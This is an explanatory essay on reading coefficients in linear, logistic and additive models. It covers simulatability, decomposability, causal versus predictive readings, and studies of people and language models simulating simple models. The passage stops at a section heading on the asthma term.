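# Simulatability, modularity and the reading of coefficients in linear models

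## What a linear model shows and what a reader may want from it

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient or weight, and adding the results. Lenders use linear models to score loan applicants, dietitians to estimate how much a patient should eat, and economists to relate schooling to income. People in all these fields call the models interpretable because anyone can look at the coefficients. Knowing what follows from a coefficient is harder than looking at it, though, and a coefficient can be the correct answer to one question but not to another.

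### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression handles outcomes that are quantities, such as a weight or an income. Its formula is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the inputs and the b's are the coefficients. The constant b₀, the intercept, goes into every prediction. An input can itself be the square or the logarithm of something: as Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, explains, "linear" describes how the coefficients enter the formula, and the inputs may be as curved as one likes.

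The Mifflin–St Jeor equation is a linear model in daily use. It estimates resting energy expenditure, the energy a body needs in a day while awake, fasted and at rest. Researchers fitted it to measurements of 498 healthy adults aged 19 to 78. The version for women is

kcal per day = 10 × weight (kg) + 6.25 × height (cm) − 5 × age (years) − 161

For a woman of 83 who weighs 58 kg and stands 152 cm tall, the sum is 580 + 950 − 415 − 161 = 954 kcal. The version for men adds 5 instead of subtracting 161. An extra input that equals 1 for men and 0 for women, with a coefficient of 166, would merge the two versions.

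The coefficients come from data, usually by least squares, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared gaps between the recorded outcomes and the predictions. Suppose three people have input values 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes 1, 3 and 2. The line ŷ = 0.5 + 0.5x passes through the first and last points but misses the middle one by 1.5, for a total of 2.25. The line ŷ = 1 + 0.5x misses the three points by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5, which is the lowest any line can reach. Because the gaps are squared, one large miss can add more to the total than several small ones.

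With a single input, the least-squares slope is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. With several inputs, the least-squares coefficients are b̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, provided the inverse exists. Here X is a table with one row per person and one column per input, including a column of 1s for the intercept, and Y is the list of outcomes.

Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, s, and then turns it into a probability:

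p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In an invented model, s = −2 + 0.5 × (number of late payments). A borrower with no late payments has s = −2 and a predicted default probability of 12%. Two late payments give 27%, and four give 50%. The coefficient is always 0.5, yet the first two late payments add 15 percentage points and the next two add 23. Each late payment multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, e^0.5, or about 1.65. So even the simplest reading of a logistic coefficient requires a conversion that many readers won't do in their heads.

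### Why people call the form transparent

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace linear regression's reputation for interpretability to its additive structure. Each input has one weight, and when the inputs are on a common scale, a reader may be tempted to take each weight as that input's contribution. This view is still common. *NIMO* (2025), which presents a hybrid of a linear model and a neural network, describes linear coefficients as "inherently interpretable feature effects". The credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

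In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) questioned researchers' common habit of declaring a whole class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few inputs, and then competing to build the best model in that class. They thought the intuition behind this was reasonable, but it leaves open whether every model in the class is equally interpretable and whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability.

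What the visible formula guarantees is transparency of form, meaning that someone can write the model down and inspect it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three levels at which one might go on to claim more:

- Simulatability is about the whole model: a person can step through it from inputs to prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability is about the parts: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
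- Algorithmic transparency is about training: we understand the procedure that finds the coefficients and can prove where it ends up.

Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. For least squares, the total squared error, plotted as height over all possible sets of coefficients, forms a smooth bowl. Ding gives a short proof that the bowl has a single lowest point if no input is an exact combination of the others. The squared error of any other set of coefficients equals the error of the least-squares set plus the squared distance between the two sets of predictions. When the condition on the inputs holds, different coefficients give a different prediction for at least one person in the data, and so a larger error.

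The condition fails if, for example, an analyst enters body weight twice, once in kilograms and once in pounds. A coefficient of 10 per kilogram and 0 per pound then gives the same predictions as 0 per kilogram and 4.54 per pound, or 20 per kilogram and −4.54 per pound. Infinitely many such pairs fit equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing among them.

A further exception is that logistic regression sometimes has no solution under its usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, which selects the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states that a solution exists if and only if the two classes overlap. If every borrower with more than three late payments defaulted and nobody else did, a steeper curve would always fit better, so the coefficients would grow without limit. *Finite-sample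 performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) states the same condition geometrically: no linear boundary separates the classes.

Apart from those exceptions, the linear model's advantage is real, because a lender that refits its model every night can check the conditions and know that there is one solution to find. Lipton contrasted this with deep neural networks, whose training came with no comparable guarantee. The guarantee covers only the fitting procedure, so it doesn't help a rejected applicant interpret the coefficient on late payments. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls the linear model's advantage in algorithmic transparency "uncontroversial", but says the model can lose simulatability when it has many inputs and decomposability when its inputs are heavily engineered.

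### Three criteria for an interpretation

Transparency describes the model, so someone who offers coefficients as an explanation also needs a way to judge the explanation. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) propose three criteria in *Interpretable machine learning*. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

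Linear models tend to achieve high descriptive accuracy with little effort. "Ten more kilocalories per kilogram" describes exactly how the Mifflin–St Jeor equation uses weight. The predictions of such a model can still be inaccurate. In *Applicability of resting energy expenditure prediction equations in Chinese nursing home residents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the resting energy expenditure of 156 residents, whose average age was 83, and compared the results with the predictions of eleven published equations. Mifflin–St Jeor came within 10% of the measured value for only 17.3% of the residents. The 83-year-old woman in the worked example above is close to the average woman in that study. The equation gives her 954 kcal a day, while the women's measured average was about 1,296.

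Simplicity doesn't explain the errors, since the Owen equation, which uses only weight (795 + 7.18 × weight for women), did best of the eleven equations. It was within 10% for 48.1% of the residents, though its errors for individuals were still large. Both formulas are equally easy to inspect, but their coefficients don't show that the typical resident was older than anyone in the Mifflin–St Jeor sample, or that, as Xu and colleagues add, most such equations come from European and American populations with different body composition.

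An inaccurate model also makes conclusions drawn from its parts less reliable. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) revisits the statistician Leo Breiman's complaint that researchers published significance levels for coefficients without asking whether a linear model could have produced their data. A variable's importance in a poor model may differ from its importance in the process that generated the data. It therefore makes sense to test the model's predictions on new cases before interpreting its coefficients.

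Relevance depends on the reader. Murdoch and colleagues note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomic model. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the reader's time and expertise also matter. A clinician at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours. A page of coefficients might therefore be useful to the scientist but not to the clinician.

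### What the model computes, what the data show, what would happen in the world

Most disputes over coefficients start because people use one number to answer three different questions.

One question is how the model's output changes when an input changes. For example, a dietitian may want to know how much lower a patient's estimate will be after her next birthday. The answer, 5 kcal, is exactly right whether or not the equation suits the patient.

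A reader may also want to know which quantities in the data go together, such as whether taller parents have taller children. Ding fits a line to the family heights that Francis Galton collected in the nineteenth century and gets a slope of 0.64, so when the parents' average height was one inch greater, the children were about 0.64 inches taller on average. The slope describes a pattern among these families, and whether it holds for other families depends on how similar they are.

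The last question is what would happen in the world if someone changed something, such as whether a job training programme would raise the wages of the people who took it. Ding calls this a much harder question, because people choose whether to enrol, and those who enrol may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their pay. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the change the model predicts has to occur in the real system.

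In *Discussion*, a comment on a paper about regression with many inputs, Wasserman (2014) objects that many textbooks blur prediction and causation by defining a coefficient as the change in the outcome when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Wasserman says this is wrong even if the linear model is correct, because the coefficient is the change in our *prediction* of the outcome. Prediction concerns E(Y | observe X = x), the average outcome among cases where we find X at the value x, while causation concerns E(Y | set X = x), the average outcome if we set X to x ourselves. The two agree when X is assigned at random. Otherwise, a causal reading needs the model to include every confounder, meaning every factor that affects both the input and the outcome.

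A coefficient can help predict an outcome without measuring a causal effect on it. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) considers a case where Y causes X and an analyst predicts Y from X. For example, wet pavement predicts recent rain very well, so a model of rain would give it a large positive coefficient, even though wetting the pavement does not cause rain. Better data or a better fit would not make the causal interpretation correct.

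Real cases are harder to spot. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, fitted to records of 14,199 patients. It was an additive model, a relative of linear regression that uses curves where linear regression has coefficients. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but only because the hospital treated them aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, it would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. The answers to the model question and the data question were both correct, but treating them as an answer to the world question could have killed people.

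The lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions shows the same shift from describing a model to making claims about data and causes, this time with a logistic regression. An early analysis by the university's own research office found a coefficient of −0.418 for applicants who were Asian and not low-income. In the model, switching that input from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of admission by about 0.66. The coefficient is less reliable as a description of the data, because the effect was no longer significant when the university's expert included certain other variables. Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed on whether race caused rejections, because significance tests on regression coefficients establish association at best.

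Professionals also make the mistake of reading coefficients causally. According to *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), researchers most commonly test causal hypotheses by applying association-based models to observational data, even though designed experiments and specialised causal methods exist. Wasserman expected most users to read coefficients causally "no matter how many warnings we give". That seems about right, and it's a reason to state the question before showing anyone the coefficient.

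### The order of the checks

The checks cover first the formula, then what its coefficients show about the data, and finally the claim being made and the person who receives it. Each failed check rules out a particular use of the coefficients.

| Check | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|
| Can the intended reader run the model? | Claiming that the reader can work out or verify a prediction from the formula |
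| Can the reader take the parts one at a time? | Explaining a prediction by pointing to a single coefficient |
| Does the coefficient have a sensible meaning with the other inputs held fixed? | Reading it as the effect of changing one input alone, even inside the model |
| Is the coefficient stable across samples? | Drawing conclusions about the data from its sign or size |
| Does the weight mark a signal, or does it cancel noise in another input? | Saying that a heavily weighted input is itself related to the outcome |
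| Is the explanation true of its stated target: model, data or causes? | Calling the coefficients an explanation of that target |
| Does seeing the coefficients help the reader with a task? | Justifying the linear model by its benefit to that reader |

A linear model that is unsuitable for one use may still be suitable for another. A model can predict well even if its coefficients vary widely from sample to sample, and an auditor may be able to interpret and act on one coefficient in a formula too long for anyone to calculate by hand.

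## Check whether a person can run the model

A lender who gives a rejected applicant the scoring formula and invites her to check the decision assumes the model is simulatable, meaning she can run it herself.

### Two definitions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton requires that a person be able to step through the model's calculations in "reasonable" time. Murdoch and colleagues go further and require that the person be able to simulate the model in their head and reason about its entire decision process.

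A dietitian with a calculator passes Lipton's test on the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, because she can calculate the result in about a minute. To pass the stricter test, she would also need to reason about the equation as a whole, for example by recognizing that losing one kilogram lowers a patient's estimate by 10 kcal, as does getting two years older.

Under either definition, the answer depends on who the reader is and how big the model is. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models aren't intrinsically interpretable, since one with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Murdoch and colleagues call simulatability a very strong constraint that models can generally meet only when they have few inputs and the underlying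 relationship is simple. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements, derived from the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

### The size of the model and the work for one prediction

Lipton points out that a model can be large even though each prediction takes little work. A decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the inputs, may have thousands of branches, but a prediction uses only the questions along one path. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted a computer's operations on one tree. An input that reached its answer at a depth of five took 17 operations, and one that reached its answer at a depth of ten took 32.

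Linear models usually have no such short paths. A model with p inputs needs p multiplications and p additions, including adding the intercept. The table assumes, for illustration, that a person with a calculator takes 10 seconds per operation and gets 1% of operations wrong.

| Inputs | Operations | Time for one prediction | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | under 2 minutes | 90% |
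| 50 | 100 | 17 minutes | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 28 hours | practically zero |

Logistic regression adds a few operations at the end to turn the sum into a probability.

A person can still run a model with many inputs when most of them are zero. Suppose a spam filter has 5,000 inputs, one for each word in its vocabulary, and each input equals 1 if the message contains that word and 0 otherwise. For a message with 40 of the words, the reader looks up 40 coefficients and adds them to the intercept. She can run the model on this message, but she still can't meet Murdoch and colleagues' requirement that she hold the whole model in her head.

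A reader who already has a linear model's sum for one case can also find the new sum after one input changes in three operations, whether the model has 5 inputs or 5,000. She subtracts the input's old value from its new one, multiplies the difference by the coefficient, and adds the result to the old sum.

### How to run the check

1. Choose the reader. If the explanation is for loan applicants, test loan applicants and not the analysts who built the model. Decide whether they may use a calculator.
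2. Set a time limit that matches the real situation. A clinician may have two minutes, an auditor a day.
3. Choose cases that the reader hasn't seen, including some unusual ones. If the output is yes or no, pick equal numbers of each.
4. Ask for the model's output. If the output is a quantity, decide beforehand how close an answer has to be.
5. Change one input slightly and ask for the new output. About half of the changes should flip a yes-or-no answer, because otherwise a reader who always says "no change" will score well.
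6. Compare the results with chance, and with the answers of similar people who haven't seen the model.

Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions at random will get 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The comparison with people who haven't seen the model shows how often questions can be answered correctly without the formula. For example, anyone can predict that a lender will refuse a borrower with nine late payments, so a correct answer to that question doesn't show that the reader used the formula.

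### What happened when 930 people tried

Slack and colleagues put both kinds of question to 1,000 people with at least a high-school education, recruited online and paid $3.50 each. Each participant worked, in random order, with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes. The data were synthetic, with two, three or five inputs, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. The researchers had also planned a version with ten inputs, but dropped it after seeing how long pilot participants took.

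The analysis covered the 930 people who said they had fully tried and who got a basic addition problem right. The correct answer was yes half of the time, both before and after the change, and the change flipped the answer half of the time. Guessing would therefore give 50% on either question.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
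| Output for the original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Output after a small change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants beat chance on the original input with all three models. After the small change to the input, they still beat chance with the tree and the logistic regression, but their results with the neural network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The difference between logistic regression and the neural network on the original input could have been luck, but participants did clearly better with logistic regression on the changed input and on both questions together.

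Slack and colleagues conclude that the results support the common belief that decision trees and logistic regressions are interpretable and neural networks are not. The ranking fits that belief, but beating chance is a weak test of interpretability. For logistic regression, 46% of the people who tried got both answers right, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. More than half got at least one answer wrong, even though the model had no more than five inputs.

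Some of the correct answers were probably lucky. If every participant either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, 64% correct would mean that only about 27% worked it out, compared with 54% for the tree. Slack and colleagues motivate their study with a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score. An attorney with a 64% chance of getting the right answer would have weak grounds for disputing the official score.

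The layout of the task probably explains part of the difference between the models. For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet that told them to multiply each input by its coefficient, add the products, and type a formula with an exponent into a Google search bar. The last step was unnecessary because the output of a logistic regression is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is above zero. One line of the worksheet also had them multiply an input by 0. I expect a shorter worksheet would produce more correct answers.

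Participants ran the neural network with the same worksheet, repeated for each node, and Slack and colleagues suggest this may be why the two models scored so similarly on the original input. For the changed input, participants saw their earlier figures but had no blanks for a new calculation, so anyone who had made a mistake the first time started from a wrong total. The worksheet also laid out the steps of the calculation, so the study doesn't show how many people could have run the model from the formula alone, which is what an applicant usually gets.

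Participants took longer on all three models as the number of operations increased, and some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees, perhaps because the logistic regressions varied little in size.

### What slows readers down

Operations differ in how hard they are for people. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Their participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, which again kept prior knowledge out of the answers. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. They varied three things:

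- New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules then reuse. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer.
- Length. Each extra line added about 1 second and each extra term in a rule's output about 2, but these effects were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings.
- Repetition of the same condition in several rules, which had no reliable effect.

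People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a new concept had its own name and definition than when it was left inside the rule, a result the researchers hadn't expected. None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably handled the harder tasks by taking more time.

The ranking may not carry over to linear models. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, that participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skim a longer list of rules for the relevant conditions. A reader can't skim a linear model, because every non-zero input enters the sum. Extra length may therefore add more difficulty there than it did in the decision sets. In separate experiments with models of apartment prices,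 people also found longer models harder to simulate.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested mathematical formulas directly. They collected 334 responses to an online survey, which asked people to estimate a formula's output or describe its behaviour. They then scored formulas by how often people were right and how confident they felt, and fitted a linear model to the scores:

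score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations nested in one another

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. One more input with its coefficient adds four to the size and two to the number of operations, which lowers the score by 1.8 points. Taking the cosine of part of the formula lowers it by 4.1, more than two extra inputs would. The model explained only about half of the variation in scores, and the survey formulas were short, so applying it to a formula with 50 inputs would be unwise. Still, it suggests that analysts should worry about transformed inputs as well as the number of inputs.

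### Making a linear model short enough

One way to shorten a linear model is to set most coefficients to zero. The lasso, a common method for this, adds a penalty to the squared error, so that the fitting procedure minimises

sum of squared errors + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

where the analyst chooses λ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops it there. With a shift of 0.5, coefficients of 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.1 become 2.5, 0, −0.7 and 0, and the reader has two products to calculate instead of four.

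According to Murdoch and colleagues, sparsity can improve predictions if only a few inputs matter. If many inputs each matter a little, dropping them loses information. Small changes in the data can also change which inputs are kept.

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) describes the load on a reader in terms of what the reader sees. It compares sparse linear models with additive models, which draw a curve for each input, and with a hybrid of the two. The sparse linear models put the lowest load on the reader but were the least accurate. Abdul and colleagues argue that a single curve can tell a reader more than several weights without taking more effort. For instance, if a risk is high for the very young and the very old, a curve shows this at once, while a single coefficient on age can't express it.

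Another way is to replace the coefficients with small whole numbers, or points. Take an invented credit model:

s = −2.1 + 0.52 × late payments + 0.98 × previous default − 0.27 × years in current job

A borrower with three late payments, no previous default and four years in the job has s = −1.62, which gives a default probability of 17%. If one point stands for 0.5, rounding gives 1 point per late payment, 2 for a previous default and −1 per year in the job. The borrower's total is −1 point, so s = −2.6 and the probability falls to 7%. If one point stands for 0.25, the scores become 2, 4 and −1, the total is 2 points, and the probability is 17% again. Rounding can therefore barely change a prediction or more than halve it, so the lender should test the rounded model's predictions as if it were a new model. The lender can also print a table that converts points to probabilities, so that nobody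 has to calculate an exponential.

Yes-or-no inputs remove the multiplication. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) presents logistic regressions on ten such inputs, each defined in plain language. For a home-equity credit task, every input is a threshold that a credit officer can check against a report and dispute. The officer adds the coefficients of the inputs that apply, which takes at most ten additions. This simple model did no worse than a language model that classified the applicants directly. The language model performed at chance and labelled 81% of applicants as at risk when only half were.

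### Language models as the reader

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the task to a language model. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic-imodels* with linear regression and other models. They showed GPT-4o only the printed text of a fitted model, such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and asked what the fitted model would predict for a given input, which input mattered most, or which input value would produce a given output. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of 157 tests, and a small tree model passed 66%. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, predicted best of the existing models but passed 17%.

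In one example, GPT-4o answered three questions about a linear formula correctly but failed to work backwards from an output to an input, which takes a subtraction and a division. The 69% measures more than simulatability, because some tests took the correct answer from the function that generated the data rather than from the fitted model. A straight line fitted to a curve could fail those tests even if the reader ran it perfectly.

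Singh and colleagues wanted models that AI agents could read, so a language model was their intended reader. Using a language model as a substitute for people needs further justification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that found simulatability scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is. The paper trains one model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, trains a second to predict them without explanations, and compares their scores.

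Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a serious problem with such substitutes. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, on cases where the classifier was right half the time. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given the class names but no explanations or examples, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations helped only a little. When the researchers hid the class names, the explanation that scored best just revealed them.

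These experiments used text classifiers and fairly small simulators, but the same thing could happen with a credit model, since any language model has learned that late payments are a bad sign. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases where the model is wrong, which makes it harder for a simulator to score well by relying on general knowledge.

Substitutes for human readers are more useful for comparing ways to present the same model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini used explanations to predict how another model would answer a modified question. Rewriting the explanations in more fluent prose hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that an explanation's information matters more than its polish. For a linear model, a language model's success can show that the printed formula contains what a reader needs, but not that a person would finish in time,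 because a computer can do 10,000 operations without getting tired.

### Does a good model have to be this simple?

The statistician Andrew Gelman has questioned whether simpler models are always easier to interpret. His example is political polling, where a model that adjusts for respondents' education is easier to interpret than one that doesn't, and a model short enough to fit on an index card would have no real advantage.

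Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a candidate, and graduates make up 70% of the people who answer the poll but only 40% of voters. The raw average is 54%, and adjusting for the share of graduates among voters gives 48%. Anyone can calculate the raw average, but it's hard to interpret because it mixes voters' opinions with their willingness to answer polls.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops models small enough to fit on an index card, agreed with Gelman and replied that her definition of interpretability depends entirely on the domain. She finds sparse models useful in medicine and criminal justice, but she also advocates interpretable neural networks for computer vision. The two positions are compatible because simulatability is only one thing a reader may want. A defendant may need to check a score by hand, while the pollster needs an estimate that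 answers the right question.

Another objection is that a simulatable model must be at human level or lower. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a person couldn't otherwise step through the model's decisions. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations. If a person could simulate a strong program that uses it, she could play as well as the program.

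This is right about a person who has the model in front of her, but the model can still do better than she could without it. A dietitian may estimate energy needs badly by eye and much better with a good equation, even though she can do every step of the equation herself. The limit is how much she can calculate in the time available. It rules out a strong game-playing program but allows a short formula that beats her unaided judgement.

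The essay proposes two kinds of simulatability. A model is decision simulatable if a person can step through its procedure and reach the same output for any input. It is theory simulatable if a person can study the algorithm for a few hours and then, without further access to it, run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search is theory simulatable because a few rules generate all the calculation. A neural network is not, because nobody can remember its weights or reconstruct them from an understanding of how it decides.

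A linear model with five coefficients passes both tests, but one with 5,000 fails both unless the coefficients follow a pattern the reader can learn. Otherwise, the reader would remember that the model multiplies and adds, but couldn't make any predictions without the list of coefficients.

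## Check whether the parts can be read one at a time

A rejected loan applicant may only want to know how her three late payments affected her score, not how the whole formula works. The lender can tell her only if that part of the model can be interpreted without the rest.

### Modularity and decomposability

Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if someone can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently. Modularity comes in degrees, and they extend it even to some neural networks, though they expect only limited insight there. Lipton's decomposability, from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is stricter because every part of the model needs an intuitive explanation.

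Take an invented credit model:

s = −2 + 0.5 × late payments + 0.8 × V17

V17 is an unlabelled score that the lender buys from a data broker. The model is modular, since the applicant can count her late payments and see that they added 1.5 to her sum, but it isn't decomposable, because nobody outside the broker knows what V17 measures. If V17 accounts for most of the differences between applicants' sums, the readable part is accurate but explains few of the rejections.

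### What additivity gives the reader

A linear model computes each term independently of the others. A dietitian using the Mifflin–St Jeor equation who finds that a scale read 5 kg too low adds 50 kcal to the estimate, whatever the patient's height or age. The prediction is the sum of the terms. For the 83-year-old woman in the earlier example, weight contributes 580 kcal, height 950 and age −415.

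However, the size of a contribution depends on the starting point. The 950 kcal for height compares her with someone 0 cm tall. A more sensible comparison is a woman of 70 who is 2 kg heavier and 8 cm taller, for whom the equation gives 1,089 kcal. Our patient's weight then contributes −20, her height −50 and her age −65, so age replaces height as the largest contribution, though the total is still 954 kcal.

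Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding any constant to one term of an additive model and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Anyone who reports contributions should therefore name the comparison case, which is often the average person in the data. The coefficients of 10, 6.25 and −5 are the same whichever case is chosen.

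A linear model computes its terms separately, but the fitting procedure chooses all the coefficients together. If an analyst adds or removes an input and refits the model, the coefficients on the other inputs can change and even switch sign. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination might raise or lower the predicted risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. "Your late payments added 1.5" fully describes what late payments contributed in this model, but not how much they would add in a model with different inputs.

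### Where the parts stop being separate

Linear models lose these advantages in several ways, and the formula can look just as simple afterwards.

Analysts often transform inputs before fitting. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that this can change what an input means, including its unit. Some changes are easy to undo. If an analyst divides body weight by its standard deviation of, say, 12 kg, a coefficient of 10 kcal per kilogram becomes 120 kcal per standard deviation, and dividing by 12 recovers the original. Principal component analysis is harder to undo mentally, because it replaces the inputs with weighted mixtures of all of them. With 40 inputs, a coefficient on a mixture that starts "0.6 × income − 0.3 × age + 0.2 × debt" has no short description.

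Feature engineering can also make inputs easier to read. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that detects clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds and ice look alike. Its developers worked with climate scientists to design three simple features, and a simple classifier using only those features was accurate and transparent. The test is whether the intended reader can say what each input measures, however much work went into producing it.

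An interaction term, which multiplies two inputs together, ties their parts to each other. Suppose a lender uses

s = −2 + 0.4 × late payments + 0.5 × unemployed + 0.3 × late payments × unemployed

where "unemployed" is 1 or 0. A late payment adds 0.4 for someone with a job and 0.7 for someone without one, so the coefficient of 0.4 is the right answer for only some applicants.

Reading one term alone can also give the wrong sign for an input's effect. Zhang and colleagues construct the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. Someone who reads only the term −0.1x₁ will expect a higher x₁ to lower the output. But when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 5, the output is 1.3, and raising x₁ to 3 increases it to 2.2. The reader has to treat the two inputs as one part, which is manageable for a pair but soon becomes hard if each input interacts with several others.

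Analysts may also code one quantity as several inputs. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, show the largest contributions to one patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days:

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays ever | 40 | 0.31 |
| Hospital stays in the last 12 months | 19 | 0.30 |
| Hospital stays in the last 6 months | 10 | 0.28 |
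| Hospital stays in the last 3 months | 4 | 0.21 |

A stay last month counts in all four rows, so nobody can change the last row without changing the others. The useful figure is the total, 1.11, which triples the odds of readmission. How the fitting procedure divided that total among the rows matters much less to the patient or the doctor.

Ranges cause a milder version of the problem. According to Lipton, FICO's credit models use inputs that record which range a borrower's number of late payments falls into. One more late payment may change nothing, or it may move the borrower into the next range and change the score by a whole step. If the analyst leaves out one range as a baseline, each coefficient is a comparison with that range, so the reader has to know which one it is.

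### The logistic link

In logistic regression, even a model with plain inputs and no interactions is additive only up to the last step, when it turns the sum into a probability. The sum is the logarithm of the odds, and statisticians call the function that connects it to the probability the link. Here is what happens when an input with a coefficient of 1 goes up by one unit:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
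|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

The odds grow by the same factor, about 2.7, in every row. But a borrower who asks how much a late payment raised her chance of rejection wants an answer in percentage points, which depends on all her other inputs.

The probability also doesn't split into contributions the way the sum does. Suppose an applicant starts at 10% and has a previous default and a recent job loss, each of which adds 1 to the sum. Either one alone would take her to 23%, and both together take her to 45%. Whichever one the lender counts first adds 13 points, and the other adds 22. Shapley values divide the increase by convention, averaging over all such orders. A lender who wants to avoid the choice can report contributions to the sum, or say what the probability would have been without the default.

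### Curves in place of coefficients

Additive models, which draw a curve for each input, keep the addition. The general form, called a generalised additive model, is

g(average outcome) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here g is the link function and each f is a function of one input, fitted to the data. If every f is a straight line, the model is a linear or logistic regression.

The pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk is one of these. Caruana and colleagues gave it 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. About 11% of patients in the data died. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70, and rises to about 0.35 at 86. The model therefore gives an 86-year-old nearly twice the odds of death of an otherwise identical 45-year-old.

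The researchers also added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs as interaction terms and drew each as a heat map. They consider these terms readable because a person can understand a pair at a glance. In the map for age and cancer, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. For a cancer patient, a doctor therefore has to look at the heat map as well as the age curve.

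They shifted every term so that its average over the training data was zero, which solves the problem of the starting point. They add that deleting a term then doesn't bias the predictions. This holds exactly for the sums but not for the probabilities, again because of the link. If the constant is −2.2 and a term is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the rest, the average predicted probability is about 14%, and deleting the term lowers it to 10%.

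Like coefficients, the curves in an additive model are fitted together, so each can depend on which other inputs the model includes. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which one input was close to a function of another, then fitted additive models that each used only one of the two. The models had similar typical errors, 0.528 and 0.539, but attributed the same effect to different inputs. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that some of their graphs would change if they added or removed inputs and retrained.

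### The asthma term

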